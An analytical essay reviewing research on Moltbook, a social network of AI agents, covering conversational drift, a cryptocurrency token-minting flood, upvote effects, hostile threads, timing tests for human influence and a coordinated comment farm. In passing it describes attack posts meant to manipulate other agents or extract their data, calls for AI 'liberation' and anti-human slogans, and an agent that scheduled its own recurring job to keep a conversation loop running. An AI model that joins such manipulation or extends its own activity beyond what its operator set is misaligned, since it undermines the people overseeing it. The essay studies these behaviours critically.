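When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the final messages each model reached with a copy of itself. Often one model moved more than the other. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would with its own copy and 1 means it ends where its partner would with its own copy, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners started to do this more. The models drifted mainly in style. Their opinions did not consistently become more extreme, and some models moved towards neutral positions.

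Less capable models can fail in a simpler way, by repeating each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 13B and Mistral Nemo, neither trained as a chat assistant, reply to each other. In 35 of 50 conversations, the two models repeated each other's phrases within 25 turns. Each model received only the other's latest text, so neither had the earlier repetitions in its prompt. This result is weak evidence about current agents, which have long prompts and memory files.

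*Agents of Chaos* describes the example closest to Moltbook, because it involves OpenClaw agents. A researcher told two agents on the chat service Discord, Ash and Flux, to answer every message from each other and always add a new question. After at least nine days they were still replying to each other, had used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and had begun designing a protocol for coordination between agents. The exchange was slow, at under 7,000 tokens a day. Flux also set up a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash, so the loop no longer depended only on the original instruction.

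Without such a rule, the same two agents stopped quickly. When a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on recent projects, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but it realized its mistake and ended the exchange after about six minutes. An earlier incident had looked like an endless loop until the researchers found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to continue.

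### Why chains end on a feed

The Discord exchanges suggest that OpenClaw agents can sustain a long conversation if something obliges them to reply. Usually nothing on Moltbook obliges them to, and until March its checklist did not include a step for checking replies.

The timing of replies supports the same conclusion. Only 9.6% of the comments in Eziz's data got a direct reply, compared with 36% in a small sample from six Reddit communities about programming and AI. The median reply came after 4.55 seconds, and 98% came within five minutes. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes would take 15 minutes on average to notice a comment. The fast replies are therefore more likely to come from software that watches the platform continuously, or from accounts adding to their own comments, than from ordinary agents that wake on a schedule.

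Most of these fast replies were in general and social submolts. In technical and philosophical ones, fewer than 2% of comments got a reply, and the median wait was over 100 seconds. If the fast replies do come from scripts, the reply ratio for ordinary agents' comments may be closer to 0.02 than to 0.15.

Eziz also found almost no sign that agents woke together every four hours. Agents that wake at scattered times see different versions of the feed, and a thread that one agent has just answered may drop off the list of newest posts before the other participant returns.

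The other participant often never returns. Price and colleagues found that the median account's first and last visible actions were only 2.48 minutes apart. The true figure must be longer, because their sample of 20,040 posts is a small part of what agents wrote in those twelve days, but many accounts probably disappeared after one visit. Eziz lists other possible reasons discussions die, including limited memory, the platform's ranking and its restrictions on posting, but the data don't show how much each contributes. The few replies that come are already fast, so speeding them up would hardly help.

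Short chains also give conversational drift little time to develop. An agent on Moltbook reads many unrelated posts on each visit, whereas a model in a two-way conversation reads a growing record of the same exchange. Yet Moltbook's agents wrote a lot about the same subjects as the paired Claude instances. In the first days, the word "consciousness" appeared about 62 times per 1,000 messages, and 68% of non-duplicate messages contained at least one word from Holtz's identity list, though that list includes common words like "think" and "feel". The average comment depth was only 1.07, so long exchanges can't be the main reason. The agents' models and personas may have favoured these subjects from the start, and posts about them at the top of the feed may have prompted more of the same.

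## The token-minting flood and what upvotes do to agents

Many of the unanswered posts on Moltbook were claims to units of a cryptocurrency token, written in a format called mbc-20, and did not invite a reply. Accounts published more than 350,000 of them on 9 February 2026. The flood could grow without replies or upvotes because the reward for posting came from outside the platform. Upvotes are the platform's own reward, and the two main studies of whether they change what agents write reach opposite conclusions.

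### How a post became a token

The mbc-20 format imitates BRC-20, a scheme for recording tokens as short texts on the Bitcoin blockchain. To claim ("mint") 100 units of a token called CLAW, an account posted this line:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

A program outside Moltbook reads these posts and tracks each account's balance, as floflo777 explains in *MBC-20*, the protocol's public code page. The owner can then claim the balance as tokens on another blockchain, Base, and sell them for ether or a digital dollar. Minting required only a post, but Moltbook limits how often each account may post, so an operator who wanted more tokens needed more accounts. The developers also gained from heavy trading because their team received 0.5% of the value of some trades.

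The format was in use within days of Moltbook's launch. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found "mint" and "CLAW" among the most distinctive words in posts about economics before 1 February. Operators could teach an agent the format with one command, which installed a set of instructions called a skill. ClawKit's *mbc-20*, a catalogue page for the skill, suggests programming agents to watch the market and mint automatically. ClawKit also lists a skill for announcing mints and recommends it to "automated bot operators".

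Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, counted 356,389 mbc-20 posts on 9 February, or 96.0% of the day's posts. They report that 59.7% of all the mbc-20 posts in their data date from that day, but this share makes the flood look briefer than it was because nine of their ten data sources end by 11 February. Necati Ayan's *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* has fuller data up to 29 March and counts 1,378,864 posts that minted tokens, launched them or registered wallets. Only 26% of these date from 9 February.

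At that day's pace, 25 new posts arrived every six seconds. An agent that fetched the newest 25 posts from the whole site would have found about one that wasn't a token command.

The flood also distorts statistics on how many posts get comments. Ayan found that 8.2% of the token posts had any comments, compared with 61.3% of conversational posts. If all the token posts are in the eight-month record that De Marzo and colleagues collected, removing them would raise the share with comments from 44% to about 62%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attributed the drop after 5 February to a sharp increase in posts, but it must therefore be partly due to the kind of post that increased.

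### Copying or scripts?

Few accounts that were already talking on Moltbook started minting, which is evidence against agents having picked up the format from each other. In Ayan's data, about 62,800 accounts wrote at least one conversational post, and only 6,362 of them ever posted a token command. About 2,600 of those talked first and minted later, the order that copying would produce. These 2,600 are 4% of the conversational accounts and 2% of the accounts that posted token commands, and their operators may have told some of them to mint.

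Most token posts came from accounts that did nothing else. On 9 February, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time, 43% of all accounts that posted during the two months. It is much more likely that operators created these accounts to mint tokens than that new agents read a feed full of minting and joined in. Reading the feed wouldn't explain why so many accounts appeared on the same day.

Signs of this appeared before the flood. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that by 5 February, accounts with 136 different names had posted an identical CLAW payload 2,411 times. They also found groups of accounts with nearly the same name, the largest with 141 numbered variants. In total, 13.7% of agents showed some sign of coordination, such as similar names, duplicate posts or activity at the same times. Duplicate posts are weak evidence of a shared operator, since the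 protocol requires everyone to write the same line, but the numbered names are harder to explain without one. Deep-C's *Moltbook Spam Filter*, an add-on that removes minting posts from an agent's feed, lists similar patterns, including names that end in "bot" or contain five or more digits.

A short script can publish a mint post without any language model, so some of these accounts may not have been agents at all.

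The evidence that operators drove the flood is therefore quite strong, but it doesn't show how many operators there were. Tracing wallets might, because an account has to link to a wallet to claim tokens, and thousands of accounts linked to one wallet would point to one owner. None of these studies reports doing this.

A feedback loop may still have run through the operators. If heavy minting made a token look popular, more people may have set up accounts to mint it. Testing this would require daily token prices and trading volumes, which the studies don't report either.

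### Complaints about the flood

Feng and colleagues searched submolts unrelated to tokens for posts that discussed mbc-20 in ordinary language. They found 886 after removing duplicates, of which 305 (34%) were complaints. They classed 217 of the complaints as strong, meaning direct objections, and 88 as soft, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs".

Minting posts had appeared in 47 of the 160 submolts they examined. This is far from the claim on Deep-C's page that every submolt had become unusable, although a few busy ones may well have been. Discussion of the flood spread further than the flood itself:

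| Submolts | Discussed the flood | Had at least one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| With minting posts | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Without minting posts | 60 | 30 (50%) |

Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents enforcing norms across communities. A simpler explanation is that agents read feeds that combine many submolts, so an agent can see the flood there and then complain in a submolt that the flood never reached. With so few submolts, the gap between 70% and 50% could also be chance.

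The complaints show that some agents reacted to what was in their feeds. But enforcing a norm would mean changing the behaviour of the accounts that break it, and an account that only runs a minting script does not read objections. The reaction was also tiny, with fewer than 900 posts discussing several hundred thousand minting posts.

### Why the flood receded

The flood faded gradually, and nobody has established what ended it. Ayan's count of token posts rises steeply until mid-February and then flattens. By March, accounts were publishing roughly as many conversational posts a day as token posts. His figures imply at least 280,000 token posts from about 12 February onwards, even if every conversational post came after that date.

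One possible cause is that the tokens ran out. Each token has a maximum supply. The example on floflo777's page has a supply of 21 million and a limit of 100 per mint, so 210,000 posts would exhaust it in about 14 hours at the pace of 9 February. Operators could then move on to another token (Ayan counts at least 29), but they would have had less reason to if buyers were losing interest.

Moltbook also changed its rules. According to *skill_book.md*, a later copy of Moltbook's instructions to agents, the platform automatically removes cryptocurrency posts unless a submolt's creator has allowed them, and most accounts must solve the garbled arithmetic puzzle before a post becomes visible. The copy has no dates for either rule, so it is unclear whether they came before the decline. The puzzle alone did not stop minting, since *Punks for Agents, Not Humans*, MoltPunks' page for an mbc-20 collection,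 includes instructions for agents on solving it. The puzzle would have been a bigger obstacle for scripts that don't use a language model.

Some operators seem to have found other uses for their accounts. Among accounts that posted both kinds of content and were active for at least a week, 59.1% became more conversational and 19.0% became less so. Ayan suggests that operators may have reconfigured their agents as minting became less rewarding, but says the data can't confirm this. Automatic removal of token posts would produce the same shift. Comparing daily counts for each token with its maximum supply and the dates of the rule changes would do much to settle the question.

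### Do agents post more after a popular post?

Upvotes are free to give and earn an agent nothing outside Moltbook except attention. Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents respond strongly to them. For each of about 45,000 agents, they found the post with the most net upvotes and calculated

share after the peak = posts written after that post / all the agent's posts

The researchers take a share above 50% to mean that an agent became more active after its success. The average was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% for those with a karma of 5. Below that, the figures were too erratic to interpret. Even on that reading, many of the less popular agents posted less after their peak.

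But 50% is the wrong benchmark for agents with few posts. Suppose upvotes have no effect and each of an agent's k posts is equally likely to be its most popular one. The average number of posts after the peak is then (k − 1)/2, and the expected share is (k − 1)/(2k):

| Posts by the agent | Expected share after the peak if upvotes have no effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 49.5% |

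The median account in Ayan's data posted three times, so a share of about 35% is close to what chance would give. Agents with more karma have usually posted more, which raises the share expected by chance towards 50%. Much of the slope that Feng and colleagues found could therefore come from differences in how often agents posted.

This does not explain the 60% among the most popular agents, but the timing of their peaks might. Upvotes were exceptionally plentiful in Moltbook's first days, when they were spread across far fewer posts. Jiang and colleagues list ten posts from before 1 February with between 53,000 and 317,000 upvotes each. If an agent's most popular post tends to come early, most of its other posts will come later, whether or not the agent noticed the upvotes. If the peak comes, on average, 40% of the way through an agent's posts, that is enough to produce a share of 60%.

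A better test would compare the change in each agent's posts per day after the peak with the change among similar agents that joined on the same day but never had a popular post. An experiment that gave upvotes to randomly chosen posts would be better still.

### Drifting away from the persona

Feng and colleagues also report that agents move away from their personas after a popular post. By persona they mean the description in an agent's public profile, which may differ from the persona file that its operator wrote and its model reads. For 9,214 agents with a description of at least 50 characters and at least three posts, they converted the description and posts into vectors and measured their average similarity before and after the popular post. Similarity fell by about a quarter overall, from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71.0% of the agents. Declines were especially common among agents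 with the most popular posts.

The flood of minting posts could well have exaggerated the average fall in similarity between agents' posts and their personas, but it probably can't explain most of the drift. A line of mbc-20 code has little in common with a description of an agent's interests, so an agent that began minting after its peak would appear to abandon its persona. Minting posts make up 57.2% of the posts in the data, and Feng and colleagues do not report removing them from this analysis. However, similarity would not fall much for an account that only ever minted, because it would be low from the start. Ayan found only 6,362 accounts that posted both minting and conversational content, compared with the 6,538 agents that drifted in the MoltNet analysis. Most of the mixed accounts that were active for at least a week also became more conversational over time.

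A more likely explanation is that agents drift over time regardless of upvotes. Feng and colleagues also followed agents that were active for at least a week, without considering upvotes. The average similarity between the agents' profile descriptions and everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. Since this average includes the early posts, the newest posts must have drifted further. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, and introductions resemble profile descriptions. Splitting an agent's history at any later post could therefore show a similar fall. Repeating the comparison with a randomly chosen post in place of each agent's peak would show how much of the drift upvotes could explain.

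The agents' posts also had little alignment with their profile descriptions to begin with. Feng and colleagues paired descriptions with random texts and found the similarity that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. Among the agents' real writing, 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments exceeded it. By this measure, posts matched the agent's own description hardly more often than random texts did. The absolute values are hard to interpret. The random pairs had a median similarity of 0.49, which is higher than the average for real posts both before and after the peak, so the two analyses apparently don't use the same scale.

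### Do agents adapt to votes or to each other?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked a more precise question. If upvotes reward an agent for writing about something, its next posts should be more like the ones that did well and less like the ones that did badly. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten. Within each group, they took the 30% with the highest net votes and the 30% with the lowest, and calculated an average vector for each set. They then measured how the next group of posts moved:

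net progress = (increase in distance from the low-scoring posts) − (increase in distance from the high-scoring posts)

If the distance from the low-scoring posts grows from 0.30 to 0.35 and the distance from the high-scoring ones shrinks from 0.30 to 0.26, net progress is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. A positive value means the agent moved in the direction voters favoured.

The researchers shuffled the scores among the posts in each group and repeated the calculation to see what would happen if agents didn't respond to votes. The real results were centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones. The same was true when they compared the wording of posts instead of their meaning.

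They tested the influence of other agents in a similar way. When an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with about 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment and about 20 from after. If the post had influenced the agent, the agent's later posts should have been more similar to it than the earlier ones. On average they were not, and the results looked much like those for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

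The study by Li and colleagues is better evidence than MoltNet on whether votes steer content, because its shuffled scores account for drift that would have happened anyway and its test checks the direction of change. The two sets of findings are compatible, since agents can drift away from their profiles without drifting towards whatever earned them upvotes.

The null result has weaknesses too. An agent needs at least 20 posts to provide two groups of ten, so the test covers only unusually active accounts, and many of those may run on scripts. A script that posts the same line every time cannot adapt. Li and colleagues do not report removing minting posts, and enough of them would pull the results towards zero even if other agents did adapt. When most posts in a group have nearly the same score, the division into high and low is almost arbitrary. The researchers also rely on how much two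 distributions overlap, which could lead them to miss a small average effect.

So the test makes strong, general adaptation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that a minority of agents adapt to the votes they receive. It also covers a short period, whereas on Chirper the clearest evidence of influence between agents appeared only after 32 weeks.

The way agents run makes a weak effect from votes plausible. A vote can influence later posts only through the memory loop, so the agent must check its score and still have it in memory when it next writes. The text of a post is already in the prompt when an agent comments on it. Ayan found that comments resembled the posts they answered more than they resembled randomly chosen posts (average similarity 0.182 versus 0.117). The difference is modest but very unlikely to be chance. Agents therefore seem to respond to what they are reading, even if it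 has no visible effect on what they write later.

### Hostile posts and hostile comments

Conflict in a thread could spread through this short-term response. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label posts and comments as hostile if they insulted or attacked someone. Hostile comments made up 13.7% of the comments on hostile posts and 3.6% of the comments on other posts. When an early comment was hostile, the share of later comments that were hostile rose from 11.1% to 25.9%.

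They call this contagion, but as with abuse on Chirper, hostile agents may have sought out hostile threads. Some subjects also provoke insults in both posts and comments, and an operator can stage an argument between several accounts. Very prolific accounts, such as those in the comment farm of 5 February, may also have contributed to the percentages.

Even if the whole association were causal, the quarrels would die out. Posts in the MoltNet data have about three comments on average, so a hostile post with that many would draw about 0.4 hostile ones. But in Eziz's data, a comment on a post drew only about 0.15 direct replies, and if a quarter of those were hostile, each hostile comment would lead to about 0.04 more. Feng and colleagues also found that most hostile comments got no reply, and that the replies to the rest were mostly neutral. Abuse on Chirper followed a similar pattern.

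### Are busy hours more harmful?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that crowds make agents behave worse, and compare this to deindividuation, the loss of individual judgement that psychologists describe in human crowds. They used a language model to label 44,376 posts from Moltbook's first five days and found a correlation of 0.77 between the number of posts in an hour and the share labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Hours with ten posts or fewer had almost no harmful content, while hours with 1,000 to 5,000 posts averaged 9.85%. In the busiest hour, which began at 16:00 UTC on 31 January, 4,995 of about 7,490 posts (66.7%) were harmful.

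One agent, Hackerclaw, may explain most of that peak. Jiang and colleagues found that it had published 4,535 nearly identical posts, often seconds apart, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". They don't give the time of these posts, but their totals narrow it down. The model labelled 4,634 posts toxic over the five days, 3,987 of them in the peak hour, which leaves 647 for all the other hours. If it labelled most of Hackerclaw's posts toxic, most of those must have come in the peak hour.

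If all 4,535 posts were made in that hour and labelled harmful, removing them would leave about 2,950 posts, of which 16% were harmful. That share is still higher than in other busy hours, but far below two thirds. A loop in which agents inflame one another would need many authors.

A rank correlation, which limits the effect of extreme values, was just as high, so the peak hour alone doesn't produce the correlation. But both activity and harmful content increased over the five days. The quietest hours came first, when agents were mostly greeting each other, and the busiest came after Moltbook had attracted widespread attention, including from people promoting tokens. Comparing busy and quiet hours within the same day would partly control for this trend.

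The flood of 9 February shows that posting can spike without bringing hostility. It was much larger than the spike of 31 January, and nearly all of it was token commands. Zhang and colleagues searched for attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents or extract their data, and found that these fell as a share of content as Moltbook grew, from about 20% on the second day they covered to about 4% later. Their definition of harm is different, though, and the 20% figure comes from few posts.

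Harmful posts in later data also came partly from very few accounts. *When Agents Talk* identified over 3,000 malicious posts among 228,684. The largest group, a scam offering automated trading signals, came from two accounts, and so did the second largest, which made false predictions of civilisational collapse.

Upvotes could still encourage harmful content if agents upvoted it more than other content. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts had an average score of 309, six times the average for other posts, and conclude that Moltbook's ranking amplifies attacks. However, four posts with scores between 586,000 and 731,000 account for more than half of the attack posts' total. The average is therefore a poor guide to how agents vote on a typical attack post, and the median would be a better one.

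## Moltbook's viral stories and comment farm: agents or their operators?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li concludes that people were behind most of these stories, mainly because the accounts that started them posted at irregular times. The study also documents four accounts that flooded the platform with comments, and one operator very probably ran all four. The evidence that people were behind the viral stories is much weaker, because irregular timing is a poor sign that a person intervened.

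### Measuring regularity

An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should leave similar gaps between its posts. An operator who tells it to post right away breaks the pattern. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.71 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. Another account leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours. The average is 5 hours and the standard deviation is 6.93 hours, so the coefficient is 1.39.

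Li counted only posts, because agents can answer mentions at any moment, and ignored gaps of less than a second. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the required five posts:

| Coefficient | Interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | regular, so autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | irregular, so human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

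The split depends a lot on the rules. In the first version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li covered ten days instead of fourteen and required only three posts. By those rules, 26.5% of accounts were regular and 36.8% were irregular.

### Scheduled agents can look irregular

Every account in this table runs on a schedule, with nobody prompting it:

| Posting pattern | Coefficient | Class |
|---|---|---|
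| Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours | 0.18 | regular |
| Wakes every four hours and posts at a random half of its visits | 0.71 | unclear |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every half hour for five days | 1.24 | irregular |
| Ten gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours | 1.58 | irregular |

An agent that posts with probability p at each visit has a long-run coefficient of √(1 − p), so it counts as regular only if it posts at more than three quarters of its visits.

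The last two patterns could easily have occurred in the data, because Moltbook's recommended interval changed on 5 February and the site had been offline a few days earlier. Li does not mention removing the outage from the gaps. This may partly explain why 39% to 48% of accounts were regular in three-day windows after the site came back, although short windows also give irregularity less time to appear.

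Some clearly automated accounts act at extremely irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running in March were irregular. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest account had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so the irregularity must come from software that works in bursts. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because this analysis included comments and set the threshold for irregularity at 0.7.

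The timing of activity on Moltbook doesn't show whether agents or their operators were behind it either. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and they take this as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively. Agents acting on their own would produce the same peaks, as well as irregular gaps, if they ran on computers that their operators switch off at night.

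The test can also mistake an operator's posts for autonomous ones. A script that publishes an operator's own text every hour has a coefficient of zero, so it would count as autonomous. One group of 156 posts about minting CLAW tokens was 64% autonomous by Li's measure, although operators' scripts probably drove much of the minting.

In Li's first version, ownership and content gave the timing test some outside support. Accounts with irregular timing were more likely to belong to X accounts with no followers (28.5% of the most irregular, compared with 18.3% of the most regular), and their posts looked more promotional or made to order. In the larger dataset, neither ownership (P = 0.42) nor content (P = 0.20) was significantly associated with timing. Li now argues that timing, ownership and content capture different aspects of behaviour. That may be true, but ownership and content then no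 longer support the timing test, which leaves the shutdown as its main validation.

### What the shutdown can show

Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours to fix its database, which researchers had found open to anyone. According to Li, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts run by people came back first, and that the timing test therefore works.

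The paper gives two incompatible explanations of what scheduled agents did. In one, the site had reset every agent's login key, so scheduled agents had to wait until their operators noticed. In the other, scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that Moltbook reset all the keys, which supports the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the order in which agents returned shows which operators were paying attention, but not who had been choosing what their agents posted.

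The result may also be partly circular. An account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a very long gap in its record, which can make it count as irregular even if it otherwise posted at regular intervals. Accounts that posted only before or only after have no such gap, so returning accounts would look more irregular than the rest even if nobody had ever prompted them.

Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. The later version of the paper puts it between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. The first version mentions 1 February, and a start on that date would give the stated 44 hours. But some posts date from that shorter period too. Docs.rs' *aidaemon 0.2.1*, a documentation page for agent software, reproduces Moltbook data with one post from the evening of 2 February and another from 01:38 on 3 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues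 also found a spike in activity on 2 February. The outage was probably shorter or less complete than Li assumed, so it doesn't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. Li finished the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Where the viral themes came from

Li traced six themes by searching for keywords, finding the earliest post or comment that matched, and classifying its author's timing. The table has five of them:

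| Theme | First appearance (UTC) | First author's timing | Share before shutdown | Share after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | 29 January, 00:42 | irregular | not reported | not reported | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | 29 January, 20:40 | irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9-fold |
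| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | unclear (0.88) | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2-fold |
| "My human", a phrase for an agent's operator | not reported | could not classify | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9-fold |

The sixth theme, posts proposing private languages for agents, fell only 1.6-fold, and Li leaves its origin open.

Li attributes the first four themes to people, and the "my human" theme to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A theme counted as human-seeded if its first author was irregular or if its share fell by more than half.

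Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started themes could be classified by timing, and accounts with regular timing were rare. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no regular one about 51% of the time.

The falls in prevalence are no better as evidence. "My human" fell almost fourfold, and Li doesn't attribute that to operators. Casual social posts fell by 60% over roughly the same period, so a drop of this size was not unusual. The argument also conflicts with the one about the shutdown, because if accounts run by people returned first, themes that depended on people should have been more common just after the restart.

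There is better evidence than timing that an operator was behind posts hostile to humans. *When Agents Talk* traces 5,295 posts with Hackerclaw's slogan to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. Hackerclaw published 4,999 of them in a single minute. A single script, probably run by one person, therefore produced far more anti-human posts than agents did in ordinary discussion. Zhang and colleagues counted only 646 anti-human posts in nine days, compared with 13,644 that were friendly to humans.

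It is harder to tell whether agents or their operators started the religion. Its founding post announced that the Church of Molt had 63 prophet seats left. Li considers this absurd humour typical of human writing, but language models can easily write it too, so the style proves little. Zhang and colleagues found 50 submolts about religion. The main one had 153 posts and a doctrine that memory survives in backups of an agent's persona file. They describe this as organic, but they did not trace who prompted the first believers.

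Li's case is weakest for consciousness. Paired Claude models drift to this subject even when nobody raises it, and the files that agents read encourage it. According to *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), OpenClaw's template for the persona file opens with the line that the agent is "becoming someone", and another template describes the start of "figuring out who you are". Lewis checked this wording months after the launch, so the January templates may have differed. Moltbook's instructions also suggested discussing life as an agent. Many agents could therefore have raised the subject independently, regardless of who raised it first.

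Lewis identifies automated accounts by their speed rather than their regularity. Dominus, an agent that posted about consciousness an hour after Li's first example, published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which is too fast for live typing. Dominus's operator could still have suggested the subject.

### Different kinds of human direction

Li divides agents into autonomous and human-influenced, which doesn't distinguish between several kinds of influence. A person can write a post and publish it from an agent's account, tell the agent to post about a subject, or describe its beliefs in a configuration file and leave it to run. Timing can detect only the first two, and only if the person acts at unusual times. An agent configured to preach could publish sermons every four hours, and the test would class it as autonomous.

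*When Agents Talk* treats these files as the main source of an agent's beliefs, tone and subjects, though some operators direct their agents closely and others leave much up to them. Once deployed, agents also react to each other and to the platform's ranking, so they may behave in ways that no operator chose. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a stronger claim from *MIT Technology Review*, where Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai says that nothing happens on Moltbook "without explicit human direction". Humans do direct an agent's setup, but not each post by an agent that runs on a schedule and picks its own subjects.

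A prompt can also determine when an agent posts without determining what it writes. In one early post that Lewis quotes, a new agent says its operator told it to go and post while he scrolled on his phone. If the account is accurate, the operator chose the timing and the agent largely chose the content. Under Li's test, such a post would count as a sign of human influence.

Public data can't show whether the agents or their operators were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz wrote that Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* uses two months of data but has the same problem. To determine how the religion started, for example, researchers would need the founding account's configuration files and a dated log of its operator's prompts.

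### Does human influence fade in replies?

Li also tried to measure how long a person's influence lasts once other agents reply. Only 267 threads had a reply to a comment. For these, Li compared text features at each reply depth and fitted exponential decay curves. The half-life was 0.58 levels of reply in threads started by irregular accounts and 0.72 in threads started by regular accounts. By this measure, the features that distinguish a human-seeded post mostly disappear after two levels of reply.

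The main feature that Li reports is length:

| Thread started by | Words in post | Words in a comment on it | Words in a reply to a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular account | 119 | 65 | 16 |
| Regular account | 67 | 68 | 38 |

These figures don't fit the description of a steady decay. With a half-life of 0.72 levels, 67 words should shrink to about 26 after one reply, or somewhat more if the curve levels off above zero, but the actual average was 68. Promotional content also rose at first, from 21.8% of posts to 27.8% of direct comments, then fell to 7.2% one level down.

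Length is a poor measure of influence, since a two-word reply can endorse everything in a post. Researchers could test influence better by planting an idea and checking whether replies still contain it. They may have little to trace, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments shared only about 3% of their vocabulary with the post, and the overlap stayed low at every depth.

Another comparison reversed between versions. Threads from regular accounts drew more comments than threads from irregular ones in the first version (24.8 compared with 21.8) but fewer in the second (14.7 compared with 24.3).

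### The comment farm

The evidence for an operator is much stronger when accounts act together. Li found that EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the initial dataset, or 32.4%. Of their comments with a readable date, 99.8% were from 5 February. That is nearly 30,000 comments per account that day, far above the daily limit of 100 in Moltbook's instructions.

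Zhang and colleagues' separate archive confirms the scale, with 96,867 comments from the same four accounts, 28% of its total. Their share of all Moltbook comments was probably smaller, because Li puts the total for the fourteen days at 3.86 million. The known farm comments are 3.4% of that, though both archives probably miss some.

The four accounts mostly chose obscure new posts. Between 97% and 99% of their targets had fewer than ten upvotes, and they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with an average of 2.4 hours for other comments. On 877 posts, at least two of the accounts commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds between them. (The paper's abstract mentions coordination within a second, but the sub-second gaps were between successive comments by a single account.)

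A single operator best explains the coordination. Li compared the 12-second gaps only with random arrivals, and unrelated scripts watching the same list of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. But four unrelated operators would be unlikely to do nearly all their commenting on the same day. There is no sign that the agents planned this together.

Three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data came from the accounts EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, and all three urged agents to awaken or become autonomous. The person behind the farm may therefore have written or prompted some of Moltbook's most visible calls for AI liberation. The posts' popularity was probably fake, since their scores were in the hundreds of thousands while the whole dataset had only 27,269 agents. Another post at the time contained working code for exploiting a flaw in the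 voting system.

The farm's comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which seems to contradict the single-operator explanation. The average similarity between comments by the same account was 0.157 for the farm and 0.258 for other accounts. Li suggests that there may have been several operators, or one who varied the text deliberately. But comments by two different farm accounts were just as similar to each other (0.160) as comments by one. The four accounts had no distinct styles, as one would expect if the same software wrote for all of them. A language model that reads each post before replying would also produce varied text without any effort to disguise it.

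### Did Moltbook stop the farm?

Li writes in the abstract that the farm's share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% "after platform intervention", but the body of the paper describes no intervention and describes the accounts as shutting down by themselves. None of the known rule changes explains the drop well. The limit of 100 comments predates the farm and had no visible effect in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, while the limits of 8 February applied only to an agent's first 24 hours. Sources disagree about when Moltbook introduced its verification puzzle, so it could have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

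The collapse may also have been smaller than it appears. Li collected comments from all posts until 5 February, but after that mainly from posts with at least 20 comments. The farm had favoured posts that few agents noticed, so if the four accounts had continued on a smaller scale, the data would have missed much of their activity. Comment farming in general continued, since the account with 58,995 actions was still active in March.

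### How common were coordinated accounts?

Zhang and colleagues looked for coordination beyond the farm, which was an extreme case. They flagged 13.7% of agents, each with at least one of four signs: text identical to another agent's, activity in the same ten-minute windows, a name from a numbered series, or comments on their own posts.

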